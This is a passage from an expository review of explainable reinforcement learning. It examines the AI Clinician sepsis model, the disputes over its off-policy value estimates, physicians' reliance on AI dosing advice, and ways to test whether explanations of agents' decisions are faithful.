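Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, use the robot study to argue that explanations can do harm even when designers show them in good faith. They describe the result as both over-trust and "over-reliance on numbers", but the evidence supports only over-trust. Participants imagined that their lives depended on the robots, but they could not control them and had no advice to accept or reject. Participants in the Ms. Pacman, tank and grid studies also had no control and no advice to act on. These experiments measured what people believed, how sure they were and what they could predict. Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance when they showed people a car's critical states and asked whether they would take control of it. Studies of physicians who receive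 treatment advice can measure reliance directly.

Research on other kinds of AI suggests how beliefs might affect decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people who trusted an AI assistant more were more likely to accept its wrong advice, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 depending on the task. People with low trust more often rejected correct advice. These correlations compare averages at each level of trust, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for individuals. They also don't show how a reward display would affect people's reliance on AI. Over-reliance might rise if the display impressed people, as the numbers impressed some of the AI students, but people might reject good advice if it baffled them, as the forecast in the Ms. Pacman study often did.

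An explanation can also reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong answers less often on hard tasks when the AI highlighted relevant information than when it gave only its answer. A larger bonus for doing the task properly had the same effect. The paper attributes this to people weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from getting it right. If that also holds for reinforcement-learning agents, a bare "right 6.2, down 3.5" should do little to prevent over-reliance, because it gives people nothing to check. A bar labelled "puddle" might do more, since people can check the map for a puddle on the lower route.

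## Sepsis treatment advice: how its values were estimated and what physicians did with it

A doctor can't check a program's estimate that one dose of a drug will bring more reward than another as easily as a person can check a "puddle" bar against the map. The best-known program of this kind advises on sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They often disagree about how much of each a patient needs, and a badly wrong dose of either can be fatal.

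### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a program that learned its doses from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They built it as follows:

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour periods and described each period by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
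2. A clustering program sorted the periods into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group is a state.
3. They divided the doses of each drug into five levels, the lowest being none. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of +100 at the end of the record, and a patient who died earned −100. The discount was 0.99 per period.
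6. Starting from a random policy, the program calculated the value of every action, switched to the highest-valued action in each state, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The AI Clinician recommends the dose with the highest Q-value, so premise 1 holds. The Q-value is easy to interpret in principle. The reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, so when a patient's record is about to end, a value of 60 means an 80% chance of survival (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60). The Q-value gives no medical reason for the dose, because the reward depends only on survival.

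On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In records from other hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the program would have recommended them 30% of the time.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

Letting an untested program treat patients would be dangerous, so Komorowski and colleagues used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from records of decisions that somebody else made. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. For each period, it divides the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose by the probability that doctors would give it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over all periods, and

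estimated value = sum of (weight × return) / sum of weights.

Suppose there are only two doses and two periods. Doctors choose each dose half the time, while the new policy gives its recommended dose 90% of the time. A period in which the doctor gave the recommended dose has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and any other period has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Patient | First dose | Second dose | Weight | Return |
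|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | recommended | recommended | 3.24 | +100 |
| 2 | recommended | other | 0.36 | −100 |
| 3 | other | recommended | 0.36 | +100 |
| 4 | other | other | 0.04 | −100 |

The doctors' average return is 0. The new policy's estimated value is (324 − 36 + 36 − 4)/4 = 80. But patient 1 has 81% of the total weight, and if that patient had died, the estimate would have been −82.

Longer records make this problem worse. If a policy always gave its recommended dose, any patient whose doctor departed from it even once would get a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore evaluated a version that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, each is still 2,376 times less likely than the recommended dose. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi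 and colleagues, 2019) reports an average record of about 14 periods. Even if doctors matched the recommendation in 80% of periods, they would match it in all 14 for only 4% of patients, and those few would largely determine the estimate.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. A rough calculation suggests that 84.5 is implausibly high. About 16.4% of these patients died in hospital, which gives an average return of 67.2 before discounting. Discounting over 14 periods reduces this to 59, close to the doctors' 56.9. By the same conversion, a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 98% of patients surviving. The records from these hospitals may have had a different average length, but a fall in mortality from 16% to around 2% would be extraordinary for a condition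 in which, as the 2018 paper notes, new treatments had repeatedly failed.

The paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This does not prove that the recommended doses were better, because doctors' doses may match the recommendations more often when patients are easy to treat.

### Rare doses and withheld drugs

A dose that few patients received can have a high estimated value by luck. Suppose that half the patients in some state survive whatever dose they receive, so every dose has a true value of 0. Doctors gave the usual dose 200 times and ten other doses five times each. The estimate for the usual dose will probably be within 14 points of zero. For each rare dose, there is a 19% chance that at least four of the five patients survived, which would give it an estimated value of 60 or more. There is an 87% chance that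 this happened for at least one of the ten. A program that picks the dose with the highest estimate will therefore probably recommend one based on only five patients. This error is called maximization bias, and here the estimates are least accurate for the doses that doctors used least.

Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) warn in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* that the treatments doctors usually give severely ill patients have consistently low values because many of these patients die, while an unusual treatment may have a high value based on very little evidence.

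Komorowski and colleagues replied to concerns about safety by reporting that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This offers limited reassurance, because the training data contained an average of roughly 260 periods per state, and 5% of 260 is only 13. In the other 237 states, doctors had taken the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

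Off-policy evaluation can also give a high score to a policy of withholding treatment. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 600 are mildly ill and 400 are severely ill. Doctors give the mildly ill no drugs, and 95% survive. They treat all the severely ill, and 60% survive. Overall, 81% survive, so if each survival scores 100 and each death −100, the doctors' policy is worth 62. A policy of giving nobody any drugs matches only the records of the mildly ill, so its estimated value is 90. If 20% of the severely ill would survive without drugs, its true value is 30.

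Importance weighting can correct for this if the records include some severely ill patients who received no drugs, because each of them gets a large weight. The correction fails if there are no such patients, or if a state mixes severely and mildly ill patients.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician's values

This problem appeared in the original results. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model and, for comparison, scored a policy of never giving either drug. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most versions, and asked how not treating patients with sepsis could be better on average.

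Komorowski and colleagues answered that the weighting discards patients who received any drug, so the score reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's own score did not have this fault, because if it did, the program would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

The developers explain the zero-drug score convincingly, but their defence of the AI Clinician's score is weak. They used importance weights only after the program had learned its doses, to score the 500 finished policies and pick one. A biased score could therefore make a policy look better without pushing its doses towards zero. Jeter and colleagues make a similar mistake when they suggest that importance weighting taught the program to avoid treating very sick patients. The developers' reply counts against a different worry, that the program learned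 to rate drugs as harmful because doctors give the most to patients likely to die.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The developers objected that this was a different model trained on a small, unrepresentative part of the data, and that one patient's case proves little. They added that the patient's real doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours. The objection is fair, so the example is not good evidence about the original program.

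The criticism of the four-hour periods is stronger. If a patient's blood pressure falls and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, the average for the period may look normal. The program could then learn that patients with normal pressure benefit from vasopressors. The developers acknowledged that four hours was "quite coarse". They defended rewarding only survival, arguing that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets and that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival.

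To show that their model of patients was accurate, the researchers simulated 2.5 million patients treated according to the doctors' policy. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of the patients in the data. This tests the model mainly on the doses that doctors usually gave. Errors about rare doses would barely affect the overall death rate, but they matter most when the program recommends an unusual dose.

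Park and colleagues asked whether the records contain enough information to tell good doses from bad ones. They trained 81 models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how illness severity would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Models that were given the doses doctors would give were hardly more accurate than models that were not. Even shuffling the doses at random made little difference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that better models might have made use of the doses. But if differences in dose have little measurable effect in these records, many differences between Q-values may be noise.

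One remedy is to show doctors a range of possible returns for each treatment, together with the model's uncertainty about it, as Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated the uncertainty by training several networks on different samples of patients. It was higher for patients whose condition was getting worse, which is when a doctor would most want to know about it. But all the samples came from the same records, so the networks' estimates could agree and still share the same bias.

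### What physicians did with bare doses and feature rankings

The dispute matters to patients only if doctors act on the advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested this with 86 intensive-care doctors and doses from the real AI Clinician. Each doctor prescribed both drugs in 16 cases, without ever seeing a value estimate. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a ranking of the measurements that had contributed most.

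Doctors who saw the AI's dose changed the amount of fluid they prescribed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, compared with prescriptions made without advice. When they also saw the ranking, the average change was 85. For vasopressors, the average change was the same with and without the ranking. Doctors were evidently responding to the dose, and the explanation added little. Some said the highlighted measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible.

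Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the advice. There was no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the study shows that the advice influenced doctors but cannot show whether they relied on it appropriately or too much.

### Physicians who saw the values

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed value estimates to clinicians. They retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients on a screen. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they read a text recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that determined the patient's state. For the fourth, they saw a bar chart of five treatments ranked by Q-value, with colours showing how often doctors had chosen each one.

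Clinicians agreed with the AI on both drugs about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. The bar chart therefore had no visible effect on agreement, although 24 decisions per display are too few to rule out a modest one. Without seeing the recommendation, clinicians would have agreed with it 33% of the time. They rated the patients they treated with the bar chart as significantly harder than those treated without AI. Since the bar chart always came last, tiredness may have contributed.

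The recordings were more informative than the rates of agreement:

- Seven clinicians made all their decisions without any visible influence from the AI.
- Twelve picked out parts of the advice, for example accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or waiting to see how the patient responded to one drug before giving the other. Even so, the AI had no influence on half of this group's decisions.
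- Three either accepted a recommendation completely or rejected it completely.
- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

Some of the reasons for rejecting advice came from how the developers had defined the actions. They had set the dose levels so that each contained a similar share of the recorded doses. As a result, one recommended amount of fluid was only 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

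The bars also influenced people in ways that had little to do with expected reward. One clinician wanted to restart vasopressors but changed to fluids after noticing from the bars' colours, not their heights, that few doctors had chosen vasopressors. Another saw the score but rejected it because they had been trained to try fluids first.

Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with common practice. They do not know which treatment was best for each patient, so neither the seven physicians who ignored the advice nor the two who always accepted some of it were necessarily wrong.

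### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) could judge reliance more directly because they invented the advice themselves. They put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a monitor, a paper chart, a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each physician saw six patients, four with safe AI advice and two with unsafe advice, such as an extreme overdose. The physicians first chose their own doses, then saw the AI's doses and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

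The screen showed four explanations at once: a description in words of how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives, a predicted change in mortality, the five most important measurements, and three influential examples from the training data. The explanations were also invented, to resemble those that real systems give.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice, which includes those who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. A senior doctor would probably have caught the error, so 92% is a reasonable estimate of how often the ward would have prevented harm, but it doesn't measure how often physicians recognized the danger themselves. The nurse also tried to talk physicians out of some decisions about unsafe advice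 and succeeded 5% of the time.

The results are encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme and therefore easier to notice than most errors. Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these physicians looked at the AI screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the eye) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Physicians fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that was not significant in such a small sample.

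Physicians apparently recognized unsafe doses from their own knowledge, not by studying the explanations. The experiment cannot show whether the description of Q-values helped or hurt, because it always appeared alongside the other three explanations.

### The October 2026 experiment

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested less obvious errors with a much larger group, 228 American critical-care physicians. Their program, which did not use Q-values, found the 100 most similar cases in a database, calculated the mortality rate after each of 12 possible treatments, and recommended the one with the lowest rate.

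They first scored this program on 6,928 patients with weighted importance sampling, limiting the largest weights so that a few patients would not dominate the result. Survival counted as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in the severity of the illness. The program's policy scored 2.97 higher than the doctors' overall, but an estimated 1.43 lower for the 40% of patients whose plausible treatments varied widely. The difference between these patients and the others was significant.

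The physicians treated four to six complex cases, all but one with AI advice. Some always saw a single recommended treatment, with a note that its mortality risk was low compared with other treatments. Others saw two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment, and Sivaraman and colleagues counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

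| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although the advice itself was optimal only 31.8% of the time. Most of this gap can't be credited to the AI, because physicians chose optimally 47.1% of the time without it, and the rise from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The clearest difference was that physicians who saw one recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid.

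With the AI's advice, physicians chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% unaided. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which suggests some over-reliance.

When the advice was poor, however, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without AI. For example, they might give the advised amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor. This increase was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the change seen with good advice, when physicians made fewer of these adjustments than they did without AI. With poor advice, adjusted treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

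Sivaraman and colleagues think that a discordant recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. More physicians reported second-guessing their plan with a single recommendation than with the other formats, and one wrote that it felt as if someone were watching. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from physicians' own accounts and a comparison the researchers added after collecting the data. The results also rest on six cases chosen for their difficulty.

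### Over-reliance or expert correction?

The studies used different kinds of advice, and only two of the four experiments displayed anything based on Q-values:

| Study | Source of the advice | Value information on display |
|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | AI Clinician | none |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023 | retrained AI Clinician | Q-value bars for one patient in four |
| Festor and colleagues, 2025, with eye tracking by Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | invented by the researchers | an invented Q-value difference in words, beside three other explanations |
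| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026 | mortality among similar patients | no Q-values, only a statement about relative mortality risk |

Experts are good at rejecting obviously dangerous doses. The 2026 experiment shows that they are less reliable when a poor recommendation looks reasonable, although they often improve on it. The same doctor may do both, moving towards the AI's advice but stopping before a dose that seems wrong.

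Counting only complete acceptance would miss partial influence. Festor and colleagues measured how far physicians moved from their first dose towards the AI's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a doctor first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.1 and then moves a tenth of the way towards the AI's dose. If the AI recommends 0.2, the dose rises to 0.11. If it recommends 0.6, the dose rises to 0.15, even though the doctor may believe they have rejected the advice.

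There is very little evidence about whether value estimates themselves cause over-reliance. None of these studies compared the same advice with and without Q-values on patients for whom the researchers knew a good answer. The closest thing to an observed case is a clinician who, on seeing the bar chart in 2023, asked, "This higher score means that they had better outcomes?" and decided to follow the advice because the data "looked pretty good". The score was the model's estimate of future reward, not a record of patients' outcomes, and it came from the method whose values Jeter and colleagues had disputed.

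## How to test an explanation method for sequential decisions

The sepsis studies tested explanations on the kind of people who would use them, which is unusual. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières found that only 55 (23%) of 238 papers directly within the field included a user study. The share is even lower for explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) collected more than 18,000 papers from the previous decade and found that only 0.7% tested their methods on people.

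A user study is only one kind of test, and it can't establish by itself that an explanation is true. Researchers use at least six kinds:

| Test | What a bad result can reveal | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | people find the explanation confusing or would not use it | the explanation is convincing but false |
| Agreement between the agent and a simpler copy | the copy behaves differently | the copy acts alike for other reasons, or differs in a few crucial states |
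| Removing or changing inputs | the features named in the explanation have no effect | the agent responded to an input it would never meet |
| Predicting the next action | people cannot apply the explanation | people could have guessed the action |
| Predicting the goal | people misjudge what the agent is trying to achieve | the explanation is wrong about single decisions |
| Doing a task with the explanation | the explanation does not help with the job | people succeeded for some other reason |

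### Opinions and behaviour

Users' ratings of explanations are easy to collect, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings measure only users' opinions. The answers may depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part, and researchers often copy questionnaires without a grounding in survey design. They want researchers to measure "actionability" instead, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do. To measure it, a researcher has to decide in advance who the explanation is for and what it should help them do. An engineer looking for a fault and a passenger deciding whether to trust a car need different explanations.

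Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a display that persuaded doctors to follow bad advice would meet it by changing what they do. The measures Gyevnar and Towers propose mostly avoid this problem because they have right and wrong answers.

Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings. People's opinions affect whether they adopt a tool, and comparing those opinions with accuracy can reveal an explanation that leaves people confident but wrong, as in the Ms. Pacman study.

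Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) collected both kinds of evidence in *CausalXRL*. Their method draws a graph of expert-chosen features, such as the number of barracks each side has in a strategy game. An arrow between two features means that one predicted changes in the other in recorded games, after the program had adjusted for the remaining features. Eight experienced players rated the graphs, and most of the average ratings were above 4 out of 5. One player couldn't make sense of two types of unit that each seemed to suppress the other, and understood the trade-off only after the experimenter helped.

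The players also predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got all eight predictions right with the graphs and four of eight right without them. If each player made one prediction each way, four did better with the graphs and none did worse. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. The comparison was also uneven, because without the graphs players could see Shapley values and look back at earlier moments, while with the graphs they could not look back. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as exploratory.

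Correct predictions may also come from learning about the game rather than the agent. For example, the graph has an arrow from barracks to light units, but this arrow could appear in a graph of almost any competent agent because barracks produce light units under the game's rules.

### When a simpler copy agrees with the agent

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the agent. Researchers often score it by its fidelity:

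fidelity = states in which both choose the same action / all states tested.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) uses this score for agents that play Atari games. SILVER is an earlier method that calculates Shapley values for the policy, finds states on the boundary between two actions and fits a simple surrogate model to them. Qian and Zhao label each boundary state with the action the agent takes there. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states and fits surrogate models to all the states the agent visited.

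High fidelity can be meaningless. One of the ReShap agents chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pacman. A surrogate that always predicts that action has a fidelity of 100% and explains nothing, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

Fidelity is also a poor guide to what happens over a whole run. These are two surrogates for a DQN agent that lands a spacecraft:

| Surrogate | Same action as the agent | Return, as a share of the agent's |
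|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | 46% |
| Logistic regression | 73% | 198% |

The score gives every state equal weight, but one wrong action just before landing can matter more than a hundred harmless differences. A mistake can also take the surrogate into states that the agent never visited, where nobody has measured agreement. If a surrogate had 99% fidelity and its disagreements were independent, it would match the agent throughout a 100-step run only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). On Atari, Qian and Zhao found that one surrogate with a fidelity of 82.9% played badly, while another with 54.7% outperformed the agent it imitated.

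Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. This makes sense if the goal is to replace the network with a policy that people can read. As evidence about the original agent, however, a return of 198% is as worrying as one of 46%, because a faithful copy should perform about as well as the original, even if the original performs badly.

Both papers include user studies, with 30 and 50 people. Participants followed a decision tree for Ms. Pacman and named the action it selects, which may differ from the agent's. The tree's features are numbers that a neural network produces, and they have no stated meaning. For example, one test in Qian and Zhao's tree is whether "feature 12" is above about 14,173. Someone could answer every question correctly without learning anything about how the agent plays.

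Zhang and colleagues used a similar score for their causal graphs. The graphs predicted the agent's action 86% of the time in a small strategy game, compared with 80% for a decision tree, but the tree was more accurate when the agent's task was to balance a pole on a cart (94% against 91%). The test included only cases where the graph linked at least one feature to the action. They state that their graphs should match the agent's behaviour but do not recover its internal reasoning.

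### An unfaithful account that predicts every action

Gyevnar and Towers describe how to test a display of Q-values by next-action prediction. Participants see the Q-values of a soldier on a grid in several situations and then predict its next action in another. Gyevnar and Towers list several weaknesses. Participants may find the answer easy to guess, and researchers have to make a shortlist if there are very many actions. A single step reveals little about a plan that lasts hundreds of steps. Researchers also can't use the test for explanations that mention the next action, since these would give away the answer.

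Value-based accounts have a more serious problem. Suppose a robot on the six squares has no value estimates and follows a fixed rule: go right if there is a square on the right, otherwise go down. An engineer calculates the correct Q-values for the grid and displays them beside the robot.

| Square | Action with the highest displayed value | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | right, 6.2 | right |
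| B | right, 8 | right |
| C | down, 10 | down |
| D | right, 5 | right |
| E (puddle) | right, 10 | right |

Anyone who picks the tallest bar will predict every move correctly. Yet the explanation "it went right because it expected the most reward" is false on every square where the robot goes right. Testing more people wouldn't reveal this, and there are no other squares to test. Moving the puddle to C would expose the error. The correct values at A would then be 3.5 for right and 6.2 for down, but the robot would still go right.

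A faithful display can also fail the test if people can't use it. In the tank game, people given both reward bars and saliency maps sometimes made worse predictions than people given no explanation. Poor predictions therefore don't show whether the explanation is false or merely hard to read.

One remedy is to grade the reason separately from the action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rescue engineer who moves south. An explanation that the engineer wants to get closer to a room with rubble is correct about both the action and the intent, while an explanation that the engineer wants to reach an unexplored room is correct only about the action. This method works if researchers know the agent's priorities independently of the explanation.

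Goal prediction, the test in the Ms. Pacman study, covers a longer period. An explanation method may score poorly on this test because it was built to answer a different question. Towers and colleagues point out that the two methods with near-chance scores were designed to explain only the next action.

The answer key can be wrong too. It normally lists the reward that the agent received in training, but an agent may have learned something else. A participant who watched the CoinRun agent and answered "move right" would get no credit if the key listed "get the coin".

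Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking people to predict an agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge, but they know of no objective way to determine the true sub-goal. Another proposal is to ask people which change to the state would make the agent act differently. This could reveal a misunderstanding of the rule-following robot, because people who trusted the bars would wrongly expect it to change course when the puddle moved. Researchers can check the answer by running the policy, although finding the smallest change that works may take a lot of computation.

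### What researchers concluded from saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. According to one claim, an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

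One of the three tested claims shows the kind of experiment that the untested claims lacked. Researchers suspected that a Pacman agent had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside the agent. It went past without eating the pellet.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognize something, which results in a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims on actor-critic agents, using versions of Atari games whose state they could alter. Most saliency methods instead blur or mask pixels, which can produce images the game would never show.

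The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim the ball at tunnels through the bricks, because its saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving all the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original highlighting. The highlight therefore depended on location. This undermines the map as evidence, but it doesn't prove that the agent never aimed at tunnels, because the experiment measured the highlights and not where the ball went.

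The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early. The size of the loss depended on the change, but the saliency of the score hardly varied. The agent was evidently sensitive to the score, so the saliency map had highlighted something that mattered, but it could not show how the agent used the score or which changes would reduce its reward the most.

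The third claim was that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first compared each enemy's distance with its saliency over 1,000 frames and found little or no relationship. They then moved enemies closer and further away, and the effect on saliency was close to zero for all five. The first comparison, which required only a recording and no intervention, was already enough to cast doubt on the claim.

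They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in other ways.

### Scores from blanking out inputs

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, turned the removal of inputs into a standard benchmark for methods that rank features by importance. It has four fidelity scores and one stability score:

| Score | Procedure | Better if |
|---|---|---|
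| AIM | replace the most important features with a fixed value, such as 0, and count how often the action stays the same | low |
| AUM | do the same with the least important features | high |
| PGI | add slight noise to the most important features and measure how far the policy's output moves | high |
| PGU | do the same with the least important features | low |
| RIS | change the input slightly and find the largest relative change in the explanation, compared with the change in the input | low |

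AIM and PGI both test whether the features an explanation marks as important affect the agent's choices, but they can rank explanation methods differently. On the spacecraft-landing task, TabularSHAP ranked first of seven methods on AIM and AUM but fifth on PGI and PGU, while TabularLIME's rankings were the reverse. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker results to the imprecision of the noise added in PGI and PGU. They may be right, but TabularSHAP is their own method, and replacing features with 0, as AIM and AUM do, also has problems. If the vertical speed is replaced with 0, the agent may sensibly choose another action because its input now indicates that the spacecraft isn't falling. This doesn't show how the agent would act without knowing the speed.

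Xiong and colleagues also calculated each fidelity score twice, once ranking features by the absolute value of their contribution and once by its signed value, and reported the better result. The published scores therefore somewhat favor methods that can produce negative contributions.

Stability is an even poorer measure of faithfulness. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect stability score, even if it is false. And if a small movement changes the agent's decision, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly.

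None of the five scores applies directly to a display of expected reward, because they test a ranking of features for one decision at a time and do not account for what the agent does next.

### Testing a claim about expected reward

Atrey and colleagues' approach also works for value-based explanations if the claim is specific enough. The explanation has to say, for example, that a certain feature makes the agent expect less reward from one action than from another and that the agent acts on this difference, rather than just "it expected more reward." Changing that feature should then change the difference, and should change the action if the other option now has the higher expected reward.

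The claim is that the robot on A goes right because the puddle on E makes going down worth 2.7 less than going right. The table shows what would happen to three different robots if someone moved the puddle after training. All three have the same display and make the same move on the original grid.

| Puddle | Detects the puddle and acts on its values | Learned a fixed penalty for going down | Follows the fixed rule, with correct values displayed beside it |
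|---|---|---|---|
| on E | right ahead by 2.7; goes right | right ahead by 2.7; goes right | right ahead by 2.7; goes right |
| removed | tie; could go either way | right ahead by 2.7; goes right | tie; goes right |
| on C | down ahead by 2.7; goes down | right ahead by 2.7; goes right | down ahead by 2.7; goes right |

The claim is true only of the robot that detects the puddle. The fixed-penalty robot's values select its action but don't respond to the puddle. The puddle accounts for the rule-following robot's displayed values, but those values have no effect on its action. Researchers have to record both the values and the action to tell these cases apart.

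The change should also be one the agent could encounter, and it should affect only the feature being tested. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant things. Putting the robot on D to see how it behaves near the puddle would be fat-hand, because D is also closer to the goal than A is. Changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor, is a useful control. If the values move as much as they did when the feature changed, the agent is probably reacting to unfamiliar input in general.

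### Predicting the agent in altered states

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* turns a similar test into a benchmark for verbal explanations. It uses three agents trained on the open-world game Crafter with different preferences: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a question such as why the agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each giving a change to the state and the action the agent should then take if the explanation is right. The benchmark makes each change, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions.

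This test is harder to pass with general knowledge of the game. In one case, two of the agents take the same action in the same state but have learned different rules, so a sensible account of good play can't be right about both. By contrast, on familiar data about loans, diabetes and reoffending, a language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. The language model had apparently been predicting what a reasonable classifier would do, since its score on the reoffending data fell from 0.78 to 0.54 when the researchers removed the number of prior crimes and retrained the classifier.

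On Crafter, explanations that a language model wrote using standard tools scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.17 for faithfulness. A dashboard that only displayed the tools' output scored 0.20 for faithfulness. The paper's proposed method breaks each draft into separate claims, tests the uncertain ones by altering the state and running the agent, and deletes those that fail. It scored 0.46. When the language model reconsidered its draft without these tests, the result scored 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests.

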